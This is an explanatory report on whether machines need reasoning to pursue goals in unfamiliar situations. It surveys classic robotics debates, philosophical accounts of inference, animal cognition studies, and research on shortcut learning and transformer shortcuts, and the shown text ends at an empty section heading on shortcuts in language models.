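# Whether machines need reasoning to pursue goals in unseen situations

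## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

Behaviour is goal-directed if it brings about some outcome, such as reaching a room or winning a game, and still does so when circumstances vary. People often manage this by thinking ahead. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed since the 1980s about whether a machine must do the same, especially in situations absent from its training.

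One side holds that a machine can pursue goals competently in new situations using only learned patterns. If that is right, a system that "only matches patterns" could still pursue goals. The other side holds that learned patterns work only while the new situation resembles the old ones in the right ways. Past that point, the machine has to reason, which means working out the consequences of its possible actions through connected intermediate steps.

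A single machine that reached its goals in new situations without reasoning would show that patterns can be enough, at least for situations of that sort. It is harder to show that reasoning is necessary. However many pattern-matchers fail, the next one might succeed, so defenders of this claim need an argument for why patterns cannot be enough. Even if patterns can be enough, many existing systems may still do some reasoning, and reasoning may be very useful.

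### Policies, training and search

A policy is the rule by which a machine picks an action, given what it observes and any goal it has been given. For a delivery robot in an office building, "turn left at the lift" is part of a policy. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a function that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. The definition doesn't specify how the function works inside, so it could be a table, a set of hand-written rules, or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers.

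Training sets those numbers. A program runs the network on examples, scores its outputs and adjusts the numbers to improve the score. In reinforcement learning, the examples come from the system's own attempts. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Model-based reinforcement learning uses an explicit model of how the environment responds to actions, while model-free reinforcement learning improves the policy directly from experience, without such a model.

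The label "model-free" describes only how a network was trained. The trained network may still contain a world model, meaning information from which one could predict the consequences of actions, whether or not the system plans with it. Richens and colleagues define a world model more precisely as any set of estimates, for every state *s* and action *a*, of the probability that the next state will be *s′*, with error within a stated bound.

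A system with a model can search, which means trying out sequences of actions in the model and comparing where they lead before acting. The delivery robot would trace possible routes on a stored map before moving. A pattern-based response, by contrast, is an action computed directly from features of the present situation, without representing what would happen next.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It too has a policy, which takes in the text so far and produces the next piece of text as its action. That text may be a command to another program. Many recent models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before answering, and a "reasoning model" is one trained to do this at length. Whether that text amounts to reasoning is still in dispute. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts how Apple researchers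 reported a complete collapse of accuracy under surprisingly simple conditions, and how such models then took gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medals demonstrate ability but don't settle how the models reached their answers, since more than one process can produce a right answer.

### Shakey, Brooks and the "model-free shortcut"

From 1966 to 1972, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built and ran Shakey, an early robot in AI's planning tradition. It had wheels, a television camera and a radio link to a large computer. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, a collection of the project's technical reports, calls the robot's model of its world the heart of the software. The model was a single data structure that the other routines could read and change. Packaged skills such as PUSH and GO TO sat above the basic motor commands. Above the skills, a planner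 called STRIPS assembled them into sequences to carry out a given task. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) introduced STRIPS and placed it among programs that search a space of "world models" for one in which the goal is achieved.

Even Shakey did not reason about every detail of its actions. Its planner selected the next packaged skill, and each skill included its own perception and error correction. Nilsson's collection compares these skills to built-in animal abilities such as walking or eating.

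The surroundings suited this method. The objects were blocks and wedges painted plain red, grey or white, the floor tiles had no markings the camera could detect, and the lighting removed nearly all shadows. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) later described the classical planning problem as one in which the world changes only when a single agent acts on it, a condition most offices don't meet.

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) proposed building a robot from many activities that run in parallel, each connected directly to the world through perception and action, with little communication between them. He reported a series of mobile robots that worked without supervision in standard offices. His slogan, as Richens and colleagues retell it, was that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot that can perceive its surroundings does not need to consult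 a stored model of them.

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a reply to Brooks, illustrates this with the example of a robot that collects drink cans. The module that moves its hand takes over as soon as the visual scene stops flowing past and a streak of red appears. Other modules make the robot wander, stop short or run away, each triggered by its own cue, and fixed wiring determines which modules override others. The robot seems to an onlooker to choose among goals, but nothing in it predicts the effect of any behaviour.

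Kirsh agreed with much of this. He thought that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, and his best example is the jigsaw puzzle. Whether a piece fits depends only on the piece and the gap, and a correct placement never spoils a later one, so a player with a well-trained eye has no reason to look ahead. But he objected that many tasks lack this structure. Cues in the present situation are enough only when they pick out actions "that have no irreversibly bad downstream effects". He expected them to fall short in several activities: dealing with other agents whose behaviour must be predicted, preparing for events beyond the reach of the senses, adapting a strategy or advice from another context, and solving problems such as making room in a full refrigerator. When someone makes tea for guests, cues can guide the pouring and stirring but may not ensure that there are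 enough cups.

This dispute doesn't carry over directly to present-day systems, for two reasons. First, Brooks's title refers to representation, which is not the same as reasoning. Kirsh pointed out that Brooks's robots were full of wires whose signals varied with features of the surroundings, which is already representation on some accounts. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, went further and argued that these robots had as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and that Brooks had really rejected central control. Second, in the approach Kirsh describes, designers had to find the useful cues themselves, which he counted among their hardest problems. Training now finds such cues automatically and on an enormous scale, so it is not necessarily limited to what designers could find in 1991.

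In 2025, Richens and colleagues returned to the question, asking whether there is a "model-free shortcut" to human-level AI. They judged that the success of model-free agents across a wide range of tasks had largely supported Brooks's view, though there was growing evidence that such agents may learn world models implicitly. They proved mathematically that agents competent across enough multi-step goals must have learned a world model, and concluded that there is no such shortcut. The proof does not show that the agents use this model to plan.

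### Goal pursuit, defined by behaviour

Goal pursuit is behaviour that reliably brings about a given outcome from different starting points and adjusts when obstacles appear. If a system takes its goal as an input, a further test is to change the goal and see whether the behaviour changes to suit it.

The definition leaves out what happens inside the system because, if pursuing a goal included weighing consequences, the claim that patterns are enough would be false by definition. The observer must also name the outcome in advance. Otherwise, a stone rolling downhill would count as pursuing whatever spot it stops at.

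Some goals are hard for any agent, so Richens and colleagues define "reliably" by comparing an agent with the best possible policy for the same goal. An agent with failure rate δ reaches the goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best policy's probability of reaching it. If the best policy gets a parcel to the loading bay 90% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must get it there at least 81% of the time. This definition does not assume that the agent is rational or has beliefs.

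A thermostat can bring a room to 20 degrees from many starting temperatures, and it compensates when someone opens a window. If someone turns the dial, it works towards the new setting. So it passes, but only within a very small range. If a lamp is placed next to the sensor, the heating goes off even though the room is cold. If the boiler fails, the thermostat keeps calling for heat because it has no other way to warm the room. It seems better to say that the thermostat pursues one kind of goal over a narrow range of conditions than to argue over whether it "really" has a goal. Hardly anyone thinks that it reasons, which shows that a system can pursue a goal without reasoning in simple cases. The dispute is about how far this holds in more complex cases.

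The digger wasp is the standard example of behaviour that only appears to pursue a goal. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes inside, comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the threshold and goes in alone again. In the engineer Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version, this happened forty times. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined "sphexish", after the wasp's genus *Sphex*, for mechanical behaviour that looks intelligent.

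The story is much less reliable than its fame suggests. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who did report forty repeats with one wasp in 1879. But he also reported that wasps in a second colony of the same species dragged the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related species and saw a wasp stop making the extra visit after a few repeats. Wooldridge left out their result, though his probable source mentioned it in the same paragraph as Fabre's.

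In 1985, Jane Brockmann ran the most systematic test that Keijzer found. For each of 31 wasps, she moved the prey to as many as fifteen different places. Twelve wasps repeated the visit inside the nest every time, ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in, five gave up searching and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition had a purpose, since prey pulled in carelessly can get stuck in the nest. Walter Teschner had noted in 1959 that some digger wasps use the visit to turn round, so for them it is part of the method of bringing in prey.

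Under the definition, the wasp partly succeeds. It fetches back a displaced cricket, but many wasps, though not all, fail to adjust when an experimenter keeps displacing it. Failure at one obstacle shows a limit on the situations in which an animal or machine pursues its goal, but does not rule out goal pursuit within that limit. The ten wasps that broke the loop do not prove that wasps reason, because a response that weakens with repetition would produce the same result.

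The delivery robot could use one of three navigation programs. The first stores one list of turns from the lift to the mail room, and fails if the robot starts somewhere else. The second stores the best next turn towards the mail room for each junction in the building. It works from any starting point without representing the consequences of its actions, but fails if someone locks a door on the route or asks for a different room. The third searches a map and can handle both changes as long as the map is right. If an observer varies only the starting point, the second and third programs look identical. The observer can tell them apart only by making a change that the table's maker did not provide for, so a claim about unseen situations has to state what kind of change it covers.

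### A ladder of novelty

"Unseen" covers very different departures from training. Sticking with the delivery robot, they can be put in a rough order.

1. A new instance. Training used a thousand floor plans drawn up by one architect, and the robot now faces plan number 1,001 from the same office.
2. A new combination. The robot has practised T-junctions and swing doors, but never a swing door at a T-junction.
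3. New starting conditions. Every training run began at the lift, and the robot now starts in a far stairwell, facing the wall.
4. A new goal. Every training run ended at the mail room, and the order is now for the kitchen, which the robot has passed many times.
5. New rules. A corridor has become one-way, or doors that used to open at a push now need a badge.
6. Greater length or depth. Training trips had at most three stops, and today's has twelve, in a fixed order.

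Length is the number of actions a task takes. Depth, as Richens and colleagues define it, is the number of sub-goals the agent must reach one after another. More of either does not always make a task harder. If the robot only ever has to go to the next room on the list, twelve stops are the old task done twelve times, and a good table of turns is enough. As in Kirsh's jigsaw example, a long task whose pieces don't interfere with one another requires no more foresight than a short one. Depth starts to matter when an early choice can ruin a later one, for instance when the battery lasts for only one of two detours.

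New rules rank above new goals because Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same one. Suppose a corridor light is on exactly when the door beneath it is unlocked. A robot that knows the two go together can plan for any goal in that building. If an electrician rewires the light, the robot also needs to know whether the lock controlled the light or the light controlled the lock, which it never had to learn. The rest of the order is less strict, because a system that handles new goals easily may well fail on a strange combination.

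Researchers often call a situation "out of distribution" when its source would rarely or never produce the training data, or when the training source would rarely or never produce the situation. The term is useful, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of novelty. Floor plan 1,001 is normally within the distribution. A badge-operated door is outside it if training never included one, and so is a twelve-stop trip, though for a different reason. A report that a system "generalises out of distribution" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies what changed. For a language model trained on a large part of the public internet, researchers first have to establish whether the situation was new at all, which is difficult.

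### What "needed" can mean

The claim that machines need reasoning to pursue goals in new situations can mean several things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

People who say machines need reasoning to pursue goals may mean that it is needed by definition. Kirsh describes a philosophical tradition in which an action differs from a twitch because the agent knows what it is doing. On that view, a thermostat never acts, however well it heats the room. No experiment can test this claim, because it is a decision about how to use words. The behavioural definition of goal pursuit does not include reasoning, so experiments can test whether machines need it.

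A more interesting version of the claim is that machines need reasoning because any real machine has limited memory and time. A machine with unlimited memory could pursue any goal without reasoning, by looking up the right action for every possible situation in a table. But a building with 60 doors, each open or locked, has 2⁶⁰ possible arrangements, more than a billion billion, which is too many to store an entry for each. A robot that checks routes on a map needs only the map and some time to think. This doesn't show that the robot must reason, because training might find a compact pattern that gets nearly all of the arrangements right without a table or a search. Most of the disagreement is about whether such patterns exist, and for which tasks. Kirsh reports that Brooks also argued from limited resources, but against reasoning, because drawing inferences and running through possibilities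 takes more time than a robot in a busy office has.

The remaining meaning is that reasoning turns up in the systems that succeed. Researchers can test this by examining machines that do well on a given rung of the ladder to see whether they represent consequences and use those representations. A positive finding would apply to those machines and the training that produced them. It wouldn't rule out another route to the same behaviour, just as the fact that all flying birds have feathers doesn't rule out bats flying without them. The finding would be stronger evidence that reasoning is necessary if machines with very different designs and training all reasoned on the rungs where they succeeded, and machines that didn't reason kept failing there.

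## What counts as reasoning

Philosophers and AI researchers use "reasoning" to mean several things, so they can disagree about whether a machine reasons even when they agree about everything it does. For example, some accounts say a delivery robot is reasoning when it traces routes on a stored map before moving, and others don't.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, ask how inference differs from one belief simply causing another. They use a case like this. Someone who has lost her keys thinks that they are in either her bag or her jacket, finds that they aren't in the jacket, and concludes that they are in the bag. Thinking about burglars might also make her believe that the back door is open, but she wouldn't have inferred that from anything.

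In *What is inference?* (2014), the philosopher Paul Boghossian proposed that a person who infers something must take the premises to support the conclusion, and must draw the conclusion for that reason. This is called the taking condition. To take the premises to support the conclusion is to represent them as supporting it, most naturally by believing that they do. Boghossian had conscious, voluntary thinking in mind, though it can be quick, as when someone concludes that the streets are wet and chooses her shoes accordingly.

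By this standard, the robot doesn't reason. Suppose it calculates that the route past the kitchen takes four minutes and the route past the stairs takes six, and sets off past the kitchen. It treats the times as a reason for its choice, but it doesn't represent them as a reason. McHugh and Way explicitly distinguish treating premises as support from taking them to be support.

One argument for the condition is that it explains why some trains of thought sound absurd. Suppose someone says, "My horoscope promised great things, so I'll pass the test, but horoscopes are no guide to test results." If inferring includes believing that the premises support the conclusion, this speaker contradicts himself. McHugh and Way reply that a weaker rule explains the absurdity just as well. Under this rule, nobody can infer a conclusion from premises while believing that they don't support it. The robot satisfies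 the weaker rule trivially, because it has no view about whether premises support conclusions.

The best-known objection is a regress that goes back to Lewis Carroll. The woman looking for her keys has two premises, that the keys are in the bag or the jacket and that they aren't in the jacket. Suppose she also needs to believe that these premises support her conclusion that the keys are in the bag. If that belief works as a third premise, the taking condition applies to the enlarged set, so she needs a fourth belief, that all three support the conclusion. Then she needs a fifth, and so on, and she never reaches the conclusion. A defender can reply that the extra belief is not a premise but helps her apply a general rule about either-or statements. But she can accept the general rule without yet taking these premises to support this conclusion, and getting from one to the other seems to require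 a further inference, which starts the regress again.

McHugh and Way do not consider these problems decisive on their own, but they find no argument for the condition strong enough to outweigh them. Boghossian responded by treating inference as primitive, meaning that nobody can analyse it into simpler parts. Even if he is right, a primitive notion gives researchers very little to look for inside a machine.

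The condition also seems to exclude young children, who probably lack the concept of a reason. *Who is a Reasoner?* discusses an experiment in which 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light panel with her head. The infants copied her when her hands were free but not when her hands were occupied. It is natural to say they figured out that she would have used her hands if that would have worked, although they can hardly have gone through those steps consciously. Boghossian himself later graded inferences by sophistication and allowed that the quick, effortless ones seem to involve no taking state.

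### Means and ends in animals

Philosophers who study animals use a less demanding notion called instrumental reasoning, or reasoning about how to achieve a goal. It involves three states: the present situation, the goal, and a means, which is a state that does not yet hold and that the agent doesn't want for its own sake. The agent reasons if it brings about the means because it represents the means as what would make the difference to reaching the goal. A fairly full version of this account requires the agent to represent that link as holding in the world, independently of its own past actions, and to be ready to change its behaviour if it learns that the link has changed. The agent does not need language, because a causal diagram or an internal simulation could carry the same information.

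An animal's behaviour alone may not show whether it meets this standard. In a troop of about a thousand rhesus monkeys, one, known as 84J, can open coconuts. He carries them to a concrete dock, the hardest and flattest surface on the island, and tosses them in a distinctive way. He may have represented the dock as a means to food, or learned the technique by trial and error.

Experimenters can narrow the possibilities by changing what the animal wants. Rats that have learned to press a lever for food press it less often after eating their fill of that food. If the sight of the lever triggered a habit of pressing, with no link to the outcome, the rats should have pressed as often as before. A greylag goose rolling a stray egg back to her nest, by contrast, completes the whole movement even if someone removes the egg just after she starts.

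Savanah, in *Can Rats Reason?* (2015), uses a much stricter standard. He defines reasoning as conscious inference that uses concepts, and accepts no behaviour as evidence of it if built-in routines or learned associations could produce the same behaviour. If a rat had reasoned that a lever delivers a sickening drink, it should stop pressing the lever altogether, but rats usually just press it less. Savanah applies the same standard to navigation. Rats that have learned to find a hidden platform in a water tank from one starting point will swim straight to it from a new one, which suggests that they have a map of the tank. But built-in mechanisms could use such a map without reasoning.

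The map-searching robot passes the less demanding test. It heads for the stairwell door, which it has no other reason to approach, because its map shows that the door leads towards the mail room, and it will choose another way if the map changes. Savanah would say that the robot doesn't reason, since chess computers "merely execute programmed instructions". But every computer does that, including one that reads each turn from a table. Savanah's standard may be right for deciding whether rats have minds like ours, but it doesn't distinguish a robot that searches a map from one that doesn't, and the dispute about machines is largely about that difference.

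### Planning, by mechanism or by effect

The nearest equivalent in AI is planning. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) observes that many definitions of planning require explicit deliberation with a model, typically by considering possible future situations. Such definitions are based on look-ahead, the mechanism, rather than foresight, its effect. The map-searching robot plans whether planning is defined by look-ahead or by foresight. But the paper also considers a deep network that has learned from examples to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. It asks whether a definition should exclude the network because of how it works inside, if its choices show the same foresight.

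"An Investigation of Model-Free Planning" (Guez et al., 2019) judges planning by three effects. A planner should cope with a huge variety of layouts, since it can work out an answer for each instead of storing one. It should learn from fairly little data, because the rules of chess are easier to learn than the value of every chess position. It should also do better with more time to think, especially where mistakes are irreversible. The paper's network, trained without an explicit model of its environment, showed these effects on puzzles such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

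This approach suited their purpose of finding out how much a general-purpose network could learn to do, but not the question of whether machines need reasoning to pursue goals in unseen situations. If "planning" is defined partly as coping with new layouts, which is what needs explaining, then a machine's success in new situations already counts towards calling it a planner, and the claim that success requires planning is nearly true by definition. The definition therefore has to refer to the mechanism.

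The effects are still useful clues. A table of moves doesn't improve with extra thinking time, so a machine that does improve is probably computing something that builds up over that time, though not necessarily look-ahead.

### Producing the steps

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that reasoning can be purely behavioural. They describe it as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity. A reasoning model imitates a person thinking aloud. It builds on what it has already written, tries different approaches and corrects some of its own mistakes. Kempt and Lavie consider understanding useful but optional, and point out that people also use methods without fully grasping the principles behind them.

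Kempt and Lavie concede that the process is brittle. One wrong step can spoil everything after it, and the models lack the common sense and experience of the world that help people notice when a conclusion is absurd. Other researchers argue that machines trained only on data have no causal expectations and so cannot strictly deduce anything. Kempt and Lavie reply that most people don't usually reason like Aristotle or Newton either.

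Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) provide evidence in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* that producing steps is not enough to count as reasoning. They trained three versions of a small language model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One version wrote each operation ("subtract 10 from both sides") followed by the resulting equation, another wrote only the operations, and the third gave its answer directly. After training on 50,000 examples each, the version that wrote the resulting equations solved 97.3% of new problems. The version that wrote only operations solved 58.7%, barely better than the 56.4% for direct answers.

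Length alone did not explain the difference. In a second task, the model answered questions about what characters in a story believed. A version that recorded the situation after each event scored 86.6%, while one that restated each event and the change it caused, at roughly similar length, scored 43.8%.

Nadgir and colleagues explain this by how much of the earlier text each new piece depends on. If the current equation is written out, the next step depends only on that equation; otherwise, the model has to rely on patterns across everything written so far. They therefore place step-by-step reasoning and pattern recognition at two ends of a spectrum.

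They also show mathematically why the reasoning end of the spectrum helps with new problems. Each possible local step is an edge in a network, and a complete solution is a path along several edges. A learner has "covered" a path once every edge on it has appeared in at least one training example, even if the whole path never has. If there are |E| edges and the examples are random paths, the expected number of examples needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the paths is at most |E|/ε. For 95% coverage, that bound is 20 examples per edge, however many paths there are. There can be far more paths than edges, so a learner can see a tiny share of the solutions and still have met every step that the rest require.

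On this picture, each step can be a learned pattern, and the way the steps connect makes the whole process reasoning. A machine can therefore rely on learned patterns and reason at the same time. The equation and story experiments used a small model, but Nadgir and colleagues also tested two larger ones, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, letting each see only the question and the most recent part of its own working. With a window about a tenth as long as the average working, both models kept roughly 90% of their usual accuracy on GSM8K and 80% on MATH-500, two sets of mathematics problems. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-14B kept only 65%. These results suggest that larger models, too, can solve many problems mostly through local steps. Working from the latest state also has a drawback. When the researchers inserted random operations into the equation solvers' working, the versions that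 wrote out every state lost more accuracy, because they tended to carry errors forward.

### A working definition

Reasoning can be defined here as reaching an action or conclusion through intermediate steps that represent possible states or consequences, build on one another and affect the result.

The requirement to represent possible states or consequences comes from instrumental reasoning and from look-ahead. "Consequences" includes what follows from premises as well as what follows from actions, so the woman with the lost keys counts as reasoning. The equation experiment shows why the steps must build on one another. The requirement that the steps affect the result keeps part of the taking condition. The thinker no longer has to represent that the premises support the conclusion, but the conclusion must still come about because of the steps.

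The definition does not require consciousness, concepts or understanding. Philosophers who connect reasoning with agency and responsibility may feel that it describes something less than reasoning, and they may be right. It also does not require correctness, so a robot that plans a route from an outdated map is reasoning even if the route leads to a locked door.

Reasoning about actions requires some information about what they would lead to, but a system can have a world model without reasoning. A robot might store a complete floor plan only to display it to visitors, and choose its turns from a lookup table. Computing in many steps isn't enough for reasoning either. Sharpening a camera image takes many operations, but none of them represents a place the robot might go. The operations-only version of the equation solver suggests that writing out steps is also not enough, and whether a model's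 written steps affect its answer has to be tested by experiment.

### Hard cases

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour, keeping only those in which one side's replies make sense. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. It repeats this after each remark, using the conversations that begin with everything typed so far. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", using "intelligence" to mean something like possessing thought or reason. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

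This machine, like the table for a building with 60 doors, is too large to build. On one rough estimate, an hour's conversation allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the size doesn't matter, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a counterexample to such a claim only has to be conceivable. He seems right, but then his example shows only that we can't tell whether a machine reasons from its sensible behaviour alone, not that any real machine could manage without reasoning.

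The lookup machine doesn't reason under the working definition, though this is less obvious than it seems, because its stored sequences contain possible continuations of the conversation. But the machine chooses at random among the sequences that match the conversation so far, so what comes later in a sequence doesn't affect the choice.

Another of Block's machines predicts what a particular person would type by computing the movements of every particle in that person's body. Its steps represent successive states of the body, build on one another and determine the output, so it seems to satisfy the definition. Block thinks it isn't intelligent, because it is calculating trajectories rather than thinking about the question. The definition could exclude it by requiring the steps to represent the problem rather than the body of someone thinking about it.

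Unlike the lookup machine, the network that copies a planning program's choices may respond well to positions the program never examined, and in those cases it can't just be repeating stored answers. But the choices it copies are only the results of the program's search. The network may have learned to go through similar search steps internally, or it may have learned which features of a position usually go with a good move. The definition counts only the first as reasoning, and an observer couldn't tell which had happened even if the network imitated the program perfectly.

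A person who applies a method from memory is also reasoning, even if she doesn't know why the method works. To solve 2x + 13 = 33, she derives 2x = 20 from the equation, and then x = 10 from 2x = 20. She would not be reasoning if she only remembered that the answer to this exercise is 10, and neither would the person in Block's example, who knows only English but has memorised replies in Chinese.

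People facing something new may reason very little. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) devised 121 board games related to noughts and crosses, almost all of them new to the participants. In one, played on a five-by-five board, a player who gets three in a row loses. They asked 238 people to judge, before playing, how likely each game was to end in a draw and how likely the first player was to win. They then compared these judgements with those of several computer models.

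The model that best matched people's judgements looks only one move ahead when choosing a move, and evaluates a game by simulating about six rounds against itself. It accounted for 81% of the variation in people's judgements across games, nearly all that any model could explain given the noise in the data. A model that searched about five moves ahead accounted for 65%, and one that moved at random for 47%. People's judgements were also sensible, in that the estimated result of perfect play accounted for 62% of their variation across the 78 games for which the researchers could estimate it.

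A close match does not prove that people run these simulations, since another process might produce similar judgements. If they do, they are reasoning under the working definition, because each imagined move starts from the position the last one left and the imagined results shape the judgement. It would then be unfair to require a machine to search deeply before crediting it with reasoning about a new game. The games were also only moderately new. They changed the board, the number of pieces per turn or the condition for winning, but players still placed pieces on a grid, as in games they already knew.

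## What counts as a statistical shortcut

When a machine does well in training and then fails somewhere new, researchers often conclude that it learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Standard tests use new examples from the same source as the training examples, so they cover only the smallest degree of novelty.

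One network they describe detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned very little about pneumonia itself, because it could recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and make a fair guess from how common pneumonia was there.

This definition compares the rule a network learned with the one its designers intended, which Geirhos and colleagues admit is "in the eye of the beholder". It doesn't mention reasoning. A network that recognises cows by their shape isn't reasoning, because it doesn't work out the consequences of anything, but if it still recognises a cow on a beach, it isn't using a shortcut either. So a machine that doesn't reason may still succeed in a new situation, depending on whether the regularities it relies on hold there. In this report, a statistical shortcut is a pattern-based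 response that relies on a regularity which held in training but may not hold elsewhere.

### Why training selects shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: one based on shape, one on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and one on location. The network also did well on new pictures with the same layout, but this didn't show which rule it had learned. When the researchers changed the locations, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so it must have been relying on location.

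Training had worked as designed, since all three rules would have scored well. People would have used shape, but nothing in the examples favoured it. In such a case, the network learns whichever rule is easiest for it, which depends on its design, the data, the scoring method and how training adjusts its numbers. A convolutional network, which applies the same detectors across the whole picture, could not have used location in this way. With the most common scoring method for classification, the network also learns little more once a simple rule works.

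Geirhos and colleagues conclude that deep networks always learn the easiest possible solution. This is hard to test without knowing in advance which solution is easiest, and they acknowledge that nobody yet understands this well. But if a network classifies objects by location, training it on a million more pictures with the same layout would clearly not push it to use shape instead. For that, it needs pictures in which shape and location give different answers.

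### Accidents, heuristics and exact shortcuts

People use "shortcut" for at least three different things, which tend to fail in different places.

Suppose the mail room had a blue door in every building where the delivery robot trained. If the robot learns to head for blue doors, it is relying on an accident of the data. Mail rooms don't need blue doors, so the rule could fail in the next building. The metal token on the X-rays was the same kind of accident. MIT EECS's *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* (2025) also reports that language models can mistakenly link certain sentence patterns with specific topics. They may then repeat those patterns instead of reasoning.

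The robot might instead take whichever corridor points most directly towards the mail room. This is a heuristic, a rule that is usually right for a good reason. Moving towards a place usually shortens the remaining walk, in familiar and unfamiliar buildings alike. Someone who knows why the rule works can predict that it will fail at dead ends.

The line between accidental patterns and heuristics is not sharp. Cows often stand on grass because they eat it, but a network that identifies cows by the grass will miss a cow on a beach. One task in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10. The shortcut is to check whether the first number is at least 5. If both numbers run from 0 to 9, this gives the right answer for 75 of the 100 possible pairs, because a large first number makes a large sum more likely.

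Cao and colleagues made 70% of their training examples follow the shortcut and 30% follow the true rule, then tested the model only on examples that followed the true rule. Averaged over this task and two similar ones, a model with ordinary training scored 68.8% for accuracy but only 19.4% for robustness. They argue that examples which encourage shortcuts are hard to detect because they reduce training error so efficiently. But their model was tiny, with about 3.2 million parameters, and they planted the shortcuts deliberately, so the result is weak evidence of how often large models behave this way.

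An exact shortcut, by contrast, takes fewer steps but still gives the right answer in every case. To find out where a hundred quarter-turns leave a dial, a person can divide 100 by 4 and see that, with no remainder, the dial is back where it started. Skipping the individual turns doesn't make her answer less reliable.

### A counter that wraps round

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied exact shortcuts in transformers, the type of network used in most language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than the number of steps in the problem. The researchers wanted to know how a network with a few layers could track the result of a hundred moves.

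Suppose a circular corridor has four stops, numbered 0 to 3, and the robot starts at stop 0. It moves forward by 3, then 2, then 3. Following the moves one at a time takes it to stop 3, then stop 1, then stop 0. If *q* is the robot's position and *σ* is a move, each step uses the rule

*qₜ* = (*qₜ₋₁* + *σₜ*) mod 4,

where "mod 4" means the remainder after dividing by 4. Each step has to wait for the previous one. But the final position after *T* moves is also

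*q_T* = (*σ₁* + *σ₂* + … + *σ_T*) mod 4.

The moves add up to 8, which leaves a remainder of 0. The order of the additions doesn't matter, so a network can add all the moves at once, in a single layer. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the length of the sequence.

Addition stops working if the corridor is straight, with a wall at each end. A robot that tries to move into a wall stays where it is, so a later move the other way doesn't cancel the failed one. Liu and colleagues proved that two layers can still be enough, because the network can find the last time the robot was at a wall and add up only the moves since then. In networks trained on this task, they found some components that weighted all earlier moves equally, as addition requires, and others that picked out the times when the robot was at a wall.

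They also proved that a shortcut exists for any system with a finite number of states. The network combines each pair of neighbouring moves into a single move, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so a hundred moves take only seven rounds. For many systems, a fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of any length. For others, the smallest of which has 60 states, no fixed number is enough if a widely held conjecture about computation is correct.

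It is unclear whether these shortcuts count as reasoning under the working definition. Merging probably does, because a combined move represents the consequence of two moves together, and later merges build on it. Adding looks less like reasoning, because a running total doesn't represent any position in the corridor until the network takes the remainder. The classification doesn't affect whether the answer is right, since a machine that skips the steps could still predict perfectly where every sequence of moves leads.

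The networks also had to learn these solutions from examples. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 systems, using sequences of 100 moves. Training covered at most a million sequences out of more than 10³⁰, so the networks could not succeed by memorising sequences. With enough layers, the best of 20 networks scored above 99% on new sequences for every system. Typical networks scored lower. On a counter with two positions, the best eight-layer network scored 99.7%, but the median was about 85%.

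The two-position counter tracks whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even. In a further test, the researchers trained transformers on sequences of 40 digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The transformers' accuracy fell when ones were much more or less common, and dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. A recurrent network, which updates its state after each digit, scored perfectly on both tests.

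Liu and colleagues suggest that the transformers counted the ones and then looked up whether the total was odd or even. This method is exact, but a network has to learn the answer for each total. In 40 fair coin tosses, 35 or more heads come up less than once in a million times, so training includes almost no examples of such totals. The networks did worse when the number of ones was unusual. An exact shortcut that a network has only partly learned can therefore act as a statistical shortcut, because it works only for totals that were common in training.

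A network that works one digit at a time needs only four facts, not the total: a 0 leaves odd as odd and even as even, while a 1 swaps them. Even short training sequences contain all four. Nadgir and colleagues found the same advantage in writing out each equation. Liu and colleagues got similar results by training transformers to write the current state after each digit and to favour recent text. These transformers also handled unusual totals and longer sequences.

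### Shortcuts in language models

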